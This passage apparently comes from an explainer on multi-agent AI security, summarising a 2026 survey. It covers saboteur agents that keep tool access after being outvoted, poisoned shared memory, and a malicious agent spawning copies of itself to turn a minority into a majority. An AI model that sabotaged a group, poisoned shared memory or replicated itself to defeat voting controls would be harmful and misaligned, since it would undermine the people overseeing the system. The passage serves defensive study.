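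Protecting the group's answer is enough if the group produces only an answer, but if members can also act on their own, an outvoted saboteur can still do harm because it keeps its access to files and tools.

In *SoK*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) survey 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems. They treat detection as a separate defence from controls on trust and voting, and point out that containing an attack doesn't undo it. A saboteur's false entries may remain in shared memory after the group expels it, and the permissions it passed on may still be valid.

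### Fixed groups and open ones

Yang and colleagues examined 44 works whose main purpose was to evaluate the security of such systems, and found problems that limit how far results like these generalise. Thirteen of the works calculated an "attack success rate", but they counted different events, so their rates can't be compared. In 21 works, the attack could also have been tried on a single agent, but only six made that comparison. Without it, a reader can't tell whether the attack was more damaging because it targeted a group. A similar comparison for defences showed that Lee and colleagues' network was hardly more accurate than one strong agent.

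Yang and colleagues also point out that agents may agree because they all relied on the same poisoned source. Neighbour filtering is vulnerable to any error the agents share. For example, if all the honest agents run the same model, they may all give high marks to the same plausible mistake.

The most serious limit is that 42 of the 44 works fixed the group's members before the test began, and the other two allowed only limited creation of new agents under one administrator. If copies count as agents, a guarantee that holds while fewer than half of the agents are malicious can fail without any honest agent turning malicious. For example, if three of ten agents are malicious and one of them creates four copies of itself, seven of fourteen are malicious.
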